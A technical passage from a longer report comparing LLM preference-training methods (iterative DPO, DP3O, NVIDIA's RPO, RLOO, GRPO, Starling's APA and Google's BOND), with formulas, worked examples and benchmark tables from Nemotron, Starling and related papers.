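The October 2024 version of RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024) gives some idea of how much the repeated rounds add, because it lists scores after each round for a later model trained from an improved SFT checkpoint. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 41.1 to 43.0, 43.8 and 44.4. On TruthfulQA it rose from 53.9 to 59.6, 63.3 and 64.7. More than half of each gain came in the first round, when all the answers still came from the SFT model. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 31.3 over the three rounds, while answers became 84% longer. The paper gives no AlpacaEval 2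 scores for the first two rounds.

In 2025, the group ran the missing comparison on mathematics. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rule-based reward instead of a reward model. RAFT used only the positive examples, while iterative DPO used the best and worst answers. According to RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, average accuracy on five tests rose from 30.2% to 44.4% with RAFT, 47.0% with iterative DPO and 51.8% with PPO.

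DPO's lead over RAFT comes entirely from the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems), where DPO solved five more problems in total. RAFT was slightly ahead on two of the other three tests, and DPO on one. This is weak evidence that training on the rejected answer helps, and researchers have since tested that more directly.

### The gain without repeated sampling

Later work has varied each part of the loop. *MaPPO* (2025) keeps the rounds and the reward model but changes the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how often the model that writes the answers receives the newly trained weights, with offline and online DPO as the two ends of the scale. After an initial DPO run, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* scores new answers with the policy's implicit reward, the log ratio in the DPO loss, instead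 of an outside judge. The method improved length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 8 points for every base model tested.

Iterative DPO helps even when its reward model is trained on the same comparisons that offline DPO would use, which is puzzling because such a reward model can't add any information to them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. A larger reward model, instead of people, labeled the training pairs and graded the results. The reward model used during training was the same size as the policy and was trained only on those labeled pairs.

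They averaged each model's win rate against the SFT model's answers and its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers. Offline DPO reached 63.3%, and three rounds of iterative DPO reached 72.7%. When they repeated the iterative run but ranked answers with the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model, it reached 66.8%. New samples alone thus gave about 3.5 points of the 9.4-point gain, and the separate reward model gave the other 5.9.

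One reason may be that DPO memorizes its labels more easily. Zhang, Zhou and Cai assigned the winner of each training pair at random, so there was nothing to learn. DPO's training loss still fell almost to zero, while the separate reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. DPO computes an implicit reward from the probability of every token, but a reward model must reduce the whole answer to one number, which seems to make noise harder for it to fit.

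They then tried to get this benefit without generating any answers. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the fixed file and uses it to estimate p̂, the probability that the chosen answer really is better. DPO normally treats this probability as 1. DP3O replaces it with

target = α + (1 − α) p̂

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the original label keeps. For A and B, p̂ is 0.73. With α = 0, the loss is lowest when the policy's own margin between the two answers corresponds to a 73% preference, which is the one-point gap in their scores. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing them apart. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO again.

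DP3O reached 68.0%, improving on offline DPO by about half as much as iterative DPO did. It took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from offline DPO's 18.2 to 19.3 and left MT-Bench unchanged at 6.5. Combining iterative DPO with the same soft targets gave the best result in the small-model experiment, 74.3%.

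The ranking changed when the labels were noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O reached 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO reached 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. The reward model had learned little from the almost random labels, and each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes.

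## NVIDIA's Nemotron: from reward-model filtering to reward-aware preference training

RLHFlow used its reward model only to rank answers, so pairs with small and large score gaps counted equally in DPO. For its Nemotron language models, NVIDIA first used its reward model as a filter, then changed the DPO loss to also account for the size of the score gap.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter chatbot for which other models generated more than 98% of the supervised and preference training data. NVIDIA used a reward model to decide much of which data to keep. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for training the reward model.

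### A reward model with five scores

NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 10,000 human-labeled examples. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model learned to predict these five ratings, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only which of two answers annotators prefer. A weighted sum of the five predicted ratings gives the overall reward.

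NVIDIA used separate ratings because a single choice between answers doesn't show why the annotator made it. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a model trained on their choices may learn to reward length. With a separate rating for verbosity, it can learn that an answer is both long and unhelpful. NVIDIA also found that predicting ratings worked better for distinguishing answers of similar quality.

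The five ratings may not all be necessary. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. A model that predicted only helpfulness got 93.0% right, and one that predicted all five ratings got 92.4%.

In its early rounds, NVIDIA had a language model compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and kept the pair only if the verdict stayed the same. It switched to the reward model because that model was more accurate on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, in which both answers look good. The reward model chose correctly 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, where guessing gets 50%. NVIDIA does not name the judge, but it can't have been among the strongest, since two versions of GPT-4 scored about 75% on the same pairs. Throwing out inconsistent verdicts would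 also have removed some of the judge's errors. Even so, the reward model was well ahead of GPT-4, and it needs to read each answer only once.

### A threshold instead of a winner

For NVIDIA's supervised data, a model wrote each dialogue, playing both the user and the assistant for three turns. It decoded greedily, always taking the most likely next token, so a second attempt at the same prompt would have given the same text. The reward model scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA dropped those below a threshold instead of using best-of-n.

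This filter chooses among prompts, whereas best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt. It needs one generation per prompt instead of n, but it drops the prompt if that answer scores poorly. It also favors easy prompts. NVIDIA had Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answer both real users' prompts and synthetic ones, and the answers to the real prompts scored lower on average. A fixed threshold would therefore remove more of the real ones, much as Meta's strict code filter removed hard problems from the Llama 3 data. The size of the effect is unknown because NVIDIA publishes neither the threshold nor the share of dialogues it dropped.

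A threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing on every prompt. This is roughly true of ratings, since a 3 for helpfulness means "mostly helpful" whatever the question, but not of Bradley–Terry scores, because training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. The researchers recommend rating-based models for filtering supervised data and Bradley–Terry models, which were slightly more accurate, for reinforcement learning.

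NVIDIA usually generated the training data with a weaker model than the one it was training. It used Mixtral to generate the first batch, then trained an intermediate checkpoint of its own 340-billion-parameter model on that data. The resulting model outperformed Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the next batch, for a later and better checkpoint. NVIDIA concluded that a model can surpass the one that generated its training data, at least when it has the stronger base model.

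### What NVIDIA disliked about DPO

The preference data included several answers per prompt, generated by various intermediate models. For the hardest examples, NVIDIA sampled several answers from its best model so far. Where possible, for example in mathematics, it chose the winner by checking answers against a known result or with a program. For most other prompts, it ranked the answers with the reward model.

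NVIDIA ran DPO first and saw the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected answers fall, the problem Meta had guarded against. Like Meta, it added an SFT loss on the chosen answer. It weighted that loss between 0.00001 and 0.001, compared with Meta's 0.2, but its β was also 30 to 300 times smaller, which shrinks the DPO updates too. Because the SFT loss imitates the chosen answer, that answer has to be good in itself, not merely better than the rejected one. NVIDIA therefore used the reward model as a filter again. Where no known result existed, it kept only pairs whose chosen answer scored well, which left 160,000 pairs.

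Long runs still overfit, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as the knowledge test MMLU. NVIDIA blamed the binary label, which doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. The rejected answer was terrible in some pairs and almost as good as the chosen one in others, but DPO trains the model to widen the margin without limit in both cases. When the two answers are close in quality, the model "unlearns" a good answer because it was paired with a slightly better one.

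### The RPO loss

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) gives each pair a margin to aim for. Two quantities go into the loss. One is the policy's own margin, the same expression that appears in DPO:

a = β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

The other is the reward model's gap, multiplied by a scale η:

b = η ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The logistic function σ turns each into a probability that the chosen answer is better, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

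RPO loss = σ(b) log[ σ(b) / σ(a) ] + (1 − σ(b)) log[ (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) ]

This is zero when a = b, meaning the policy separates the two answers by as much as the reward model does. DPO is the special case of RPO in which b is infinite for every pair, because σ(b) is then 1, the second term vanishes and the rest is −log σ(a), the DPO loss.

The slope of the loss shows the practical difference. As a grows, the RPO loss changes at the rate σ(a) − σ(b), and the DPO loss at σ(a) − 1. At the start of training a = 0 and σ(a) = 0.5. With η = 1, which is what NVIDIA used:

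| Reward gap | Target probability, RPO | Initial push, RPO | Target probability, DPO | Initial push, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 |

RPO updates on the clear win almost as strongly as DPO does, but barely updates on the narrow one. If a overshoots its target, RPO narrows the gap between the answers, whereas DPO keeps widening it. RPO's smaller updates on narrow wins also limit the damage from ranking errors, which are most likely when two scores are close. If the reward model misranks a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 points, both methods start by updating in the wrong direction, but RPO's update is a tenth as strong as DPO's.

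A drawback of RPO is that, unlike best-of-n and DPO, it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten would raise the target for the narrow win from 0.55 to 0.88. A one-point difference in helpfulness ratings has no built-in meaning as a probability, so the developer has to choose the conversion rate, η.

β matters as well. To reach a margin of 0.2, the log-probabilities of the two answers must move apart by 0.2/β, which is 0.2 when β = 1 and 200 when β = 0.001. NVIDIA searched that whole range and does not report its choice. At the low end, training would probably stop long before the policy reached most of its targets. The gap would then control how hard RPO pushes on each pair, but not where it stops.

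If RPO matched every gap with η = 1, the policy would be the optimal solution to PPO's objective. DP3O, the 2026 method that softens DPO's labels with a reward model's estimate, has the same target as RPO when it ignores the original label.

### Scores after each stage

NVIDIA trained the model on code, then on general dialogues, then with DPO, and finally with three rounds of RPO. Each RPO round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference π₀.

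| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |

These MT-Bench scores are not comparable with RLHFlow's. NVIDIA used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrected 13 wrong reference answers, which lowers scores by about 0.8 on average.

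DPO barely changed most scores, and the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. The new loss may not account for the whole gain, because the data changed at the same time. For RPO, NVIDIA relaxed the filter on chosen answers and used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000. RPO also started from a model that had already been through DPO, and its learning rate was at the top of the range NVIDIA had tried for DPO. NVIDIA doesn't report a second round of DPO on the 300,000 pairs, which would have shown how much the loss contributed.

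The IFEval gain may also have come from the training prompts. NVIDIA built some of them by adding constraints from the templates published with IFEval, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a program could check which answers complied. The model therefore trained on preference data with the same kinds of constraint as the test. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of these preference pairs each stage contained.

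The gains after the first round were small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall in its score between rounds amounts to four problems and the rise to eight.

### A controlled test of RPO

NVIDIA published the missing comparison the following year. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) held the data fixed and varied the loss. They used NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of quality, both to label the training data and to grade the results. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 dialogues, then sampled several answers to each of 120,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random other answer as rejected.

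The table gives the share of held-out prompts on which each trained model beat its own starting point. "Fresh" means the model wrote new answers throughout training.

| Method | Answers | Judge in training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed, 2 per prompt | The grader itself | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO | Fixed, 2 per prompt | The grader itself | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO | Fixed, 4 per prompt | The grader itself | 70.2% | 77.1% |
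| RPO | Fresh, 4 per prompt | The grader itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO | Fresh, 4 per prompt | The grader itself | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO | Fresh, 4 per prompt | Reward model trained on the pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

On the same fixed pairs, RPO did no better than DPO, which makes it less likely that the new loss caused the jump in the 2024 model. The result isn't conclusive, because Sun and colleagues tuned each method and kept its best checkpoint on validation prompts. This would hide RPO's main benefit if that benefit is preventing overfitting in long runs. They also paired the best answer with a random one, so their pairs probably included fewer near ties than a set drawn from many models.

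Fresh answers helped more than the choice of loss. With four answers per prompt, switching RPO from fixed to fresh answers raised its win rate by more than 8 points at both model sizes. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. Offline RPO also improved with each round, and the gap between it and RPO with fresh answers narrowed.

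Sun and colleagues also tested RPO against a reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several answers and weights each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. They show mathematically that RLOO is a version of RPO that uses squared distance instead of KL divergence. For answers A to D from the earlier example, which scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, RLOO's initial weights are +1.83, +0.50, −0.17 and −2.17, which are GRPO's mean-baseline weights multiplied by 4/3. RPO converts the scores to shares of 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%, then subtracts the 25% that each answer starts from, which gives weights of +0.36, −0.03, −0.11 and −0.22. RPO therefore pushes hardest toward the best answer and slightly lowers B, while RLOO pushes hardest against the worst answer and raises B.

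RPO also trained more steadily than RLOO. In the runs that Sun and colleagues plot, RPO's reward rose faster with less drift from the reference model, while RLOO's training broke down midway. The 7-point difference between the 70-billion-parameter models comes from a single run of each.

The results above the bottom row may not carry over to practice, because a developer normally has no access to the true judge, only to a reward model trained on its verdicts. When Sun and colleagues trained such a model on the preference pairs and optimized against it, the reward model's score kept rising while the true judge's score fell. Offline DPO on the same pairs did much better. Sun and colleagues recommend training online when a strong reward model or a verifier is available, and repeated offline training on newly labeled answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, when a developer's main resource is human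 labeling.

They also found MT-Bench too noisy for this kind of work. Its scores fluctuated during training while the average reward rose clearly, so the small MT-Bench differences between stages of the 340-billion-parameter model mean little.

### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE with human preferences

Four months before that study, NVIDIA had also seen online training do better, in its case using a reward model trained on human judgments. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair of existing HelpSteer2 answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". After they removed pairs on which annotators disagreed, 7,118 remained. The comparisons added information to the ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

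NVIDIA tried two ways of using preference strength to train the reward model. The first was Meta's margin from Llama 2, which requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The resulting model scored 91.5% on RewardBench, the same as one trained without a margin. The second multiplied the ordinary loss by the preference strength (1, 2 or 3), so that a strong preference counted like several copies of the pair, and that model scored 92.7%. The score reached 93.7% when NVIDIA started from the model trained on helpfulness ratings and then trained it on comparisons, and 94.1% after extrapolating the weight change from the comparison training.

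Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further with three algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE (the leave-one-out version) used the best reward model, while DPO trained directly on the human comparisons.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
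| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and length is the average number of characters in an MT-Bench answer.

Only PPO and REINFORCE trained on newly generated answers, so the gap between them and DPO can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The experiment didn't test best-of-n fine-tuning, which could have used the same reward model and prompts.

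PPO and REINFORCE are more directly comparable because both trained on fresh answers to the same prompts, scored by the same reward model. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because its critic's estimates can be biased or unstable, whereas REINFORCE averages the rewards of the other three answers. REINFORCE also raised the reward-model score much further than PPO did. Part of its lead on Arena-Hard may come from length, since its answers were 27% longer than the starting model's and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. But its length-controlled AlpacaEval score also rose by almost 20 points, so length is unlikely to be the full explanation.

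### Llama-Nemotron: a different method for each size

By 2025 NVIDIA was building reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The three described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) are based on Meta's Llama models. NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning to train them to reason by imitating other models, chiefly DeepSeek-R1. For general chat prompts, it drew several answers from DeepSeek-R1 and used its own 70-billion-parameter reward model for rejection sampling. Chat made up only about 40,000 of the 33 million examples.

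NVIDIA also tried rejection fine-tuning on Super, the middle model, but left it out because it brought no gains. The company gives no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were already better than the best Super could generate.

After supervised training, the recipes diverged.

| Model | Scientific reasoning | Instruction following | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
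| Nano (8 billion parameters) | Imitation only | Offline RPO | No separate stage |
| Super (49 billion) | Imitation only | RLOO with a verifier | Online RPO |
| Ultra (253 billion) | GRPO with known answers | RLOO with a verifier | GRPO with a reward model |

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for Ultra's reasoning because imitation seemed to have reached its limit. After supervised training, Ultra scored 66.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The finished model scored 76.0%. In 2025 NVIDIA wrote that distillation sets an upper bound on the student's performance, the opposite of its conclusion in 2024. But the 2024 student had a far stronger base model than its teacher and went through preference training after the imitation stage, while the 2025 teacher was already one of the best open models.

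The GRPO stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA did not repeat it for the smaller models, partly because of the compute required and partly because preliminary experiments suggested that small models gain more from imitating a strong teacher. NVIDIA also started Ultra's reinforcement learning from an earlier supervised checkpoint because this gave better final results, even though later checkpoints had higher scores. Meta reported a similar conflict between heavy supervised training and later reinforcement learning for Llama 4.

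With a strong reward model, two rounds of online RPO raised Super's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved its results on every other benchmark except IFEval. The reward model had no special training in mathematics or code, so NVIDIA speculates that this stage helped Super use skills it already had. With η = 3 and β = 0.00001, a score gap of 0.2 between two answers would require their log-probabilities to move apart by 60,000, which no run will reach. At these settings, RPO in effect weighted newly generated answers by their scores, with almost no limit on how far training could push their log-probabilities apart.

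NVIDIA found that tuning for IFEval, which measures instruction following, could lower Arena-Hard scores and vice versa, so for Super it merged the weights of several checkpoints to balance the two. For Nano, it used offline RPO on the model's own answers, first to improve control over when the model reasons and then to improve instruction following. Nano's IFEval score rose from 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning on and to 82.1 with it off.

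### Nemotron 3: reinforcement learning takes over

The next generation dropped preference training in favor of GRPO, which also uses the size of reward scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained first on about 18 million filtered examples from stronger models, then with GRPO on tasks that a program or a judge model can check, and then with GRPO against a reward model. To test whether more supervised training would have worked as well, NVIDIA compared a model given reinforcement learning after about three passes over the supervised data with one that continued supervised training to about five passes, where it converged. Reinforcement learning matched or beat the longer supervised run in every area tested.

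NVIDIA tested DPO as a way to stop the model from calling tools, such as a Python interpreter, that it didn't have. It sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems and labeled them by correctness and by whether they called a missing tool. Just 50 steps of DPO reduced such calls from 8.3% to 0.7% of answers on GPQA and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 69.2%. NVIDIA left this stage out of the released model because reinforcement learning had achieved comparable results.

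NVIDIA also switched to a generative reward model, a large language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA believes such models are harder to exploit. Its training data included HelpSteer3, a newer set of human comparisons. Comparing every pair of 16 answers would take 120 judgments per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. The model being trained then produced longer and longer hidden reasoning, although the reward model received only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for reasoning and answers that were shorter than others for the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy.

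NVIDIA's researchers disagree on the order of training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a switch from the separate stages of earlier models to training on all tasks at once, and the Nano team found that training on one kind of task often did lasting damage to performance on others. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes training on one domain after another and reports that later stages rarely harmed earlier skills. It also puts the human-preference stage first, because this improved reasoning as well as style. The results probably differ because the two projects used different models and task mixes, and both findings could be true.

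NVIDIA still selects among samples to build its supervised data, but the selection rule now depends on the task. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a judge model picks the best of five answers to financial questions. For questions about very long documents, NVIDIA samples eight solutions and keeps the shortest reasoning that leads to the most common answer. For programs that run on its own chips, it keeps the fastest one that works. For customer-service dialogues, it simulates each scenario 16 times and keeps the successful runs. It drops scenarios in which all runs succeed or all fail, so this rule deliberately removes easy prompts, unlike the 2024 threshold.

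Success alone proved too weak a test for long tasks, because an agent can fix a bug after pointless cycles of editing and testing, and supervised training would copy those cycles along with the solution. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA therefore also discarded runs that showed such habits or used forbidden commands. While training Super, NVIDIA had also found that supervised fine-tuning on long agent tasks often made the model worse at other tasks. Super's reinforcement learning reuses the expert runs, but trains only on steps where the model's next action is uncertain and rewards actions similar to the expert's.

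Ultra's pipeline also adds on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers, which gives the student fresh samples and far more detailed feedback than one score per answer. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), the 120-billion-parameter Super also goes through this distillation, after supervised training and reinforcement learning with both verifiers and human preferences. One of its teachers specializes in alignment. The 30-billion-parameter Lightning gets only supervised training and reinforcement learning with verifiers.

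## Starling and Gemma: training online against a reward model

Google's Gemma models and Starling, a 2023 chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley, were trained online, meaning that each model learned from the answers it was currently writing. Their developers designed the training algorithms to improve on standard reinforcement learning. NVIDIA adopted online training later, and by the end of 2025 used it for most of its post-training.

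The argument for online training extends RLHFlow's argument for drawing new samples in each round. An online method samples new answers after every few updates, so it can correct new mistakes almost as soon as they appear. However, sampling, scoring and training have to run together, and the policy gets more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. Meta trained online only in the last stage of Llama 2-Chat.

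This report treats Starling as a comparison case because its developers list no rejection-sampling stage, in which a model is fine-tuned on the best of several samples. Gemma's algorithm has two parts, one of which is this kind of fine-tuning.

### Starling's rankings and reward model

Zhu, Frick and colleagues released *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human annotators. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes AI feedback as cheaper and faster than human judgments. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt in the team's dataset, Nectar. According to The Decoder, Nectar has 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons. Each prompt yields 21 comparisons, one for each pair of answers.

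The reward model started as a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat. PromptLayer's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* describes its training as K-wise maximum likelihood, which treats a whole ranking of K answers as one observation. In the usual version, the Plackett–Luce model, the judge picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, and so on:

probability of a ranking = Πᵢ exp(rᵢ) / ( exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K) )

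Here rᵢ is the score of the answer in place i, Πᵢ is the product over the places, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the result. With the scores of A to D from the earlier example (2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0), the judge has a 61% chance of picking A first, a 57% chance of then picking B from the remaining three, and an 82% chance of then picking C over D. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has a probability of 29% and a loss of 1.25. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

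OpenAI split its rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, but pairs from one ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then ranking A above C adds no information, and a K-wise loss avoids counting it as separate evidence. The K-wise loss can't correct a judge's systematic errors, though. GPT-4's rankings depend partly on the order of the answers in its prompt, and one distorted ranking can put many of the 21 pairs in the wrong order.

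### Conditioning on the quality of the source

Starling started from OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model. *OpenChat* (2023) introduced that model's training method, conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT), which is designed for data of mixed quality. The data came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the answers came from GPT-4 and many more from the weaker GPT-3.5, but nobody had rated them individually.

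C-RLFT uses the source of a conversation as a rough quality label. It gives GPT-4's conversations more weight in the SFT loss and adds a short source label to the text of each conversation. The model learns to answer differently depending on this source label, and users always supply the GPT-4 one, which Starling's prompts still contain.

C-RLFT resembles filtering by score, except that it keeps the weaker data and labels it as weaker for the model. Despite its name, it doesn't run a reinforcement learning loop. It also can't distinguish a good GPT-4 answer from a bad one.

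### How APA differs from PPO

The Starling team used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) for the online stage. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues had developed APA at Berkeley and Microsoft because they found that PPO was unstable and used samples inefficiently (*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, 2023).

APA starts from the ideal solution to a KL-penalized objective, applied to single tokens. In that solution, a token's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(Aₜ/λ), where Aₜ is the token's advantage and λ sets the strength of the penalty. APA trains the policy toward this target with a squared error:

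APA loss = average of ( log[ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ] − Aₜ/λ )²

Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1. A token with an advantage of 0.05 then has a target log ratio of 0.5, which makes it 1.65 times as likely as under the original model. An advantage of −0.05 makes it 0.61 times as likely. The formula omits the constant that would make the probabilities sum to one, because that constant is close to 1 when the targets are small.

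PPO's clipping limits only how far the policy can move from the version that wrote the current batch, so with a 20% limit, ten batches in a row could still make a token six times as likely. A separate KL penalty has to prevent this. APA always measures change from the original model, and its loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots the target, as in NVIDIA's RPO. APA has one main setting to tune instead of several, but it saves no memory because it still needs a critic to estimate the advantages.

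Zhu and colleagues also tested advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is close to a soft version of best-of-n fine-tuning. AWR trains on every sample with the SFT loss, weighted by exp(Aₜ/λ). Suppose A to D each had a single advantage, equal to its score minus the average of the four, and λ were 1. Their shares of the total weight would then match PPO's ideal solution, from 61% for A to 3% for D. AWR still imitates D a little, whereas APA pushes D's probability down in proportion to its negative advantage. AWR also starts each round from the previous round's policy, so its target keeps moving, as it does in repeated best-of-n fine-tuning.

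### The evidence for APA

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Stack Exchange questions, with settings chosen so that each method moved the model about equally far from the original. APA reached a higher reward than PPO and AWR, and its answers beat PPO's in comparisons judged by GPT-4. They also trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. With 125 million and 1 billion parameters, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training, while APA's did not. PPO was more stable with 6 billion parameters, so its instability may be partly due to small model size.

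The PPO baseline largely used a library's default settings. Without the KL penalty, PPO learned about as quickly as APA but moved further from the original model for the same gain in reward. APA's advantage in these experiments is therefore mostly better control of the trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. Zhu and colleagues mention DPO and fine-tuning on the best sample as alternatives but did not test either.

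They also warn that APA's performance can drop sharply on a fixed dataset. The loss sets targets only for tokens that appear in the samples, so once the policy generates text unlike those samples, the loss doesn't constrain the probabilities of its next tokens. Drawing new samples from the current policy solves this because they cover the text it now generates. AWR handled fixed data better, perhaps because imitation keeps a policy near the text it trains on.

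### What Starling gained

Starling's model card lists scores before and after the online stage, alongside those of a DPO-trained model that also started from Mistral's base model.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | C-RLFT | 7.81 | 88.5 | 64.3 |
| Starling alpha | C-RLFT, then APA | 8.09 | 92.0 | 63.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | SFT, then DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |

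AlpacaEval here is the original version, which compares answers with text-davinci-003's and does not correct for length.

Starling beat Zephyr by 0.75 points on MT-Bench, but its starting model, OpenChat 3.5, was already 0.47 points ahead of Zephyr before any online training, so the comparison is weak evidence about how APA compares with DPO. The same model card lists both GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat as trained with SFT and PPO, yet GPT-4 scores 8.99 and Llama-2-70B-chat scores 6.86, so the starting model and the data clearly matter a great deal.

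The online stage added 0.28 points on MT-Bench and slightly lowered the MMLU score. This fits the team's view, reported by The Decoder, that RLAIF mainly improved helpfulness and safety and did little for basic abilities. The model card warns that the model can be verbose in rare cases and recommends a temperature of 0 to reduce this.

GPT-4 ranked the training answers and also graded MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The Starling team points out in the release notes on the Ollama model registry that the MT-Bench result depends on GPT-4's scoring and that the model needs further human evaluation. A useful control would be to fine-tune OpenChat on the top-ranked answers in Nectar. If that raised the score as much, the gain would come from GPT-4's preferences and not from online training.

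For the next version, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues replaced APA with PPO and the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 34-billion-parameter one. The MT-Bench score rose only from 8.09 to 8.12. The team also started from a newer OpenChat model, so the two scores can't show which algorithm or reward model was better. The model card gives no reason for returning to PPO, but Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who worked on the APA paper and both versions of Starling, evidently did not consider APA essential.

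### BOND: learning the whole best-of-n distribution

Google's Gemma recipe connects online training directly to rejection sampling. *BOND*, short for best-of-n distillation (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), aims to train a policy whose single answers follow the same distribution as the best of n sampled answers.

They first worked out that distribution. Let p(y) be the share of the original policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. When repeated answers are rare,

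best-of-n probability of y ≈ n · π₀(y | x) · p(y)ⁿ⁻¹

At n = 8, the best possible answer becomes 8 times as likely as before. An answer better than 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

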